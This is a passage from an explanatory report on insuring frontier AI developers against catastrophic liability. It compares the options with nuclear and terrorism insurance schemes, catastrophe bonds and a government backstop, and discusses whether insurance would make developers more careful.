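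American nuclear companies already have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their own property. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each reactor site. Members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. Trout reports that after one company ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

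Copying this would be harder in AI. When the nuclear institute was founded after Three Mile Island, most electricity companies had local monopolies and lost little by sharing safety information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and a mutual's inspectors would need to see details of each developer's models that its rivals would want to know. Using engineers on loan from the developers, which Trout suggests as a source of expertise, would make secrets harder to protect. An independent staff with strict secrecy rules might be acceptable, but the mutual would have to compete with the developers to hire scarce specialists.

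Competition law is a smaller obstacle. Trout writes that the US McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much federal antitrust law, although the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. He proposes that if developers refuse to cooperate, the government should require them to buy cover and should push insurers to provide it through a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers. He expects premiums to be higher in such a pool than in the mutual, which gives developers a reason to form the mutual first.

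#### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond would bring in money from investors. Suppose the mutual issued a $500 million bond:

1. Investors put $500 million into a trust for three years.
2. They receive interest, plus a premium from the mutual for taking the risk.
3. If a defined AI disaster happens, the trust gives some or all of the money to the mutual to pay claims.
4. If it does not, the investors get their $500 million back.

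The trust would already hold the full sum, so victims would not depend on the investors' ability to pay. Setting aside the full sum also makes the cover expensive, because each dollar in the trust supports only this policy, while an ordinary insurer can use the same dollar of capital to support several unrelated policies.

Some researchers hope the price of such bonds would show how likely investors think a disaster is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because developers know much more than investors and someone would still have to assess the risk before issuing the bond. Defining a disaster could also be difficult. A hurricane bond can pay when the wind reaches a certain speed, but courts might take years to decide whether a model caused a loss.

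#### The government's layer

The government would pay losses beyond what the private layers could cover. Trout and colleagues argue that the government will probably have to help after a large enough disaster anyway, so it should agree the terms beforehand and ask for something in return. It could require stronger security, more disclosure, or premiums from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

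This would improve on the terrorism programme, which charges insurers nothing in advance. The government would still struggle to set the premium, for the same reasons insurers do. It would also face pressure to keep the price low for an industry it considers important to national security.

### Who has asked for a backstop

Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that some industry officials, whom it did not name, had called for the American government to provide a liability backstop. Trout and colleagues make the most detailed public case for one.

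OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been more cautious, writing in November 2025 that AI could cause harm on a scale only the government could deal with, such as a huge cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies. He therefore accepts that the government may have to step in after a disaster, but rejects a formal programme that might charge developers for that protection.

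No government appears to have created a liability backstop for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to report their safeguards. This disclosure could help underwriters, but it doesn't provide money to pay claims. The state's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have more clearly made developers liable for some catastrophes.

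### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The small number of developers makes a shared scheme fragile. After an accident at one of the 94 working American reactors, the other 93 would probably keep earning money to pay their share, unless regulators shut many of them down. An AI disaster, however, might lead governments to restrict every developer's models at once. The four other developers in the earlier example would then have to find $7.6 billion just as their revenue fell. Collecting some of the money in advance, as a mutual would, reduces this problem.

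The limits of an AI disaster are also less clear. Radiation can spread across borders, but a reactor has a fixed location and a known amount of fuel, so engineers can model the area at risk. A biological weapon designed with AI's help could spread worldwide. Victims abroad might sue in their own courts, which would not have to respect an American liability cap. AI also has no equivalent of the international agreement on nuclear compensation that the United States belongs to, though even that agreement adds only about $57 million for an American accident, according to the NRC.

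After a nuclear meltdown, it is clear which reactor failed, even though it may be hard to prove that radiation caused a particular cancer. But an attacker could use AI models from three companies and a free one that anyone can download, and strict liability would not help victims decide which developer to sue. Trout acknowledges that current law would probably not hold developers liable for many disasters caused by interactions among AI agents, because it would be hard to show who caused them.

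AI models also change much faster than reactors. Trout replies that models are easier to test, because testers can attack a live model thousands of times at little cost, while nobody can deliberately melt down a working reactor as a test. Such testing helps much more with common failures than with rare disasters.

Terrorism is an imperfect comparison too. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies have produced three-quarters of the returns on large American shares since ChatGPT's launch. A serious AI disaster could therefore reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived, leaving them less money to pay those claims.

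### Whether insurance makes developers more careful

A developer that will not bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that its liability cap subsidises nuclear companies by letting them avoid the full cost of severe accidents. Supporters answer that the act gives victims a dependable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be right, because a cap can help victims of accidents that fall below it while shifting the cost of larger ones to other people. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and say there is evidence it has created moral hazard.

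Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that private insurers would do much to counter this problem in AI. They argue that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage companies to reduce safety risks. Insurers can also reduce their losses by helping customers win lawsuits, which does not prevent harm.

Trout replies with examples of insurers that did improve safety. Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for airbags. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and new laws probably also contributed to these improvements.

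Studies that look at individual customers are more useful. One found that American drivers who chose to let an insurer monitor them were already safer, and then became 30 per cent safer still. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made companies less careful, but cover for catastrophic ones, such as leaks from large storage tanks, appeared to improve safety. Trout concludes that insurers try harder when a single loss could hurt them badly.

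Nuclear insurers also seem to have understood their risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report in the 1970s had estimated one every 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, premiums usually include an extra charge for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been deliberately cautious rather than unusually well informed.

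### When insurance works as regulation

According to Trout's 2025 paper, insurance can reduce risk only if two things are true. First, something must already be making companies less careful than they should be. He finds that this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers tend to punish a company for products that harm them. Second, insurers must have the means and the motivation to reduce the risk. The table assesses frontier AI against the main conditions in his paper.

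| Condition | Why it helps | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies take too little care | Insurance has a problem to correct | Probably, because developers are racing each other and rivals benefit from their safety research |
| A few large customers with high limits | Inspections are worth the cost | Partly, because there are few developers but their limits are low |
| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm pays better than fighting lawsuits | No |
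| A risk that changes slowly | Safety measures stay useful | No |
| Accidents rather than crimes | Attackers do not adapt to each new safeguard | Partly, because criminals can misuse models |
| A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual | It understands the industry and shares its interests | Partly, because specialist start-ups exist but a developers' mutual does not |
| Little competition between insurers | An insurer keeps the benefit of its own safety work | No |

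Frontier AI fails several of these tests, but a law could help it pass some of them. Congress could clarify liability and require high coverage limits, and a compulsory scheme would probably produce a single specialist insurer. A law could not make the technology change slowly or stop criminals from adapting.

If liability depended on negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer low safety standards. Courts often judge carelessness by what other companies do, so a developer that invented a better safeguard could make the insurer's other customers look negligent. Trout argues that strict liability would remove this incentive, since the insurer would have to pay whether or not a developer had met the usual standard.

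He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. A broad requirement would apply to many AI companies, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would probably sell this cover but would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest companies would use their own captives. He prefers a narrow requirement for a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Only insurers with strong financial ratings could provide it, and captives with a single owner would not be allowed.

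Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year. That is at least 20 times the rate for nuclear sites. At 6 to 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, roughly a day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. But Trout expects insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million. If Congress imposed the requirement before a mutual or joint pool was ready, the law would require developers to buy insurance that nobody sold.
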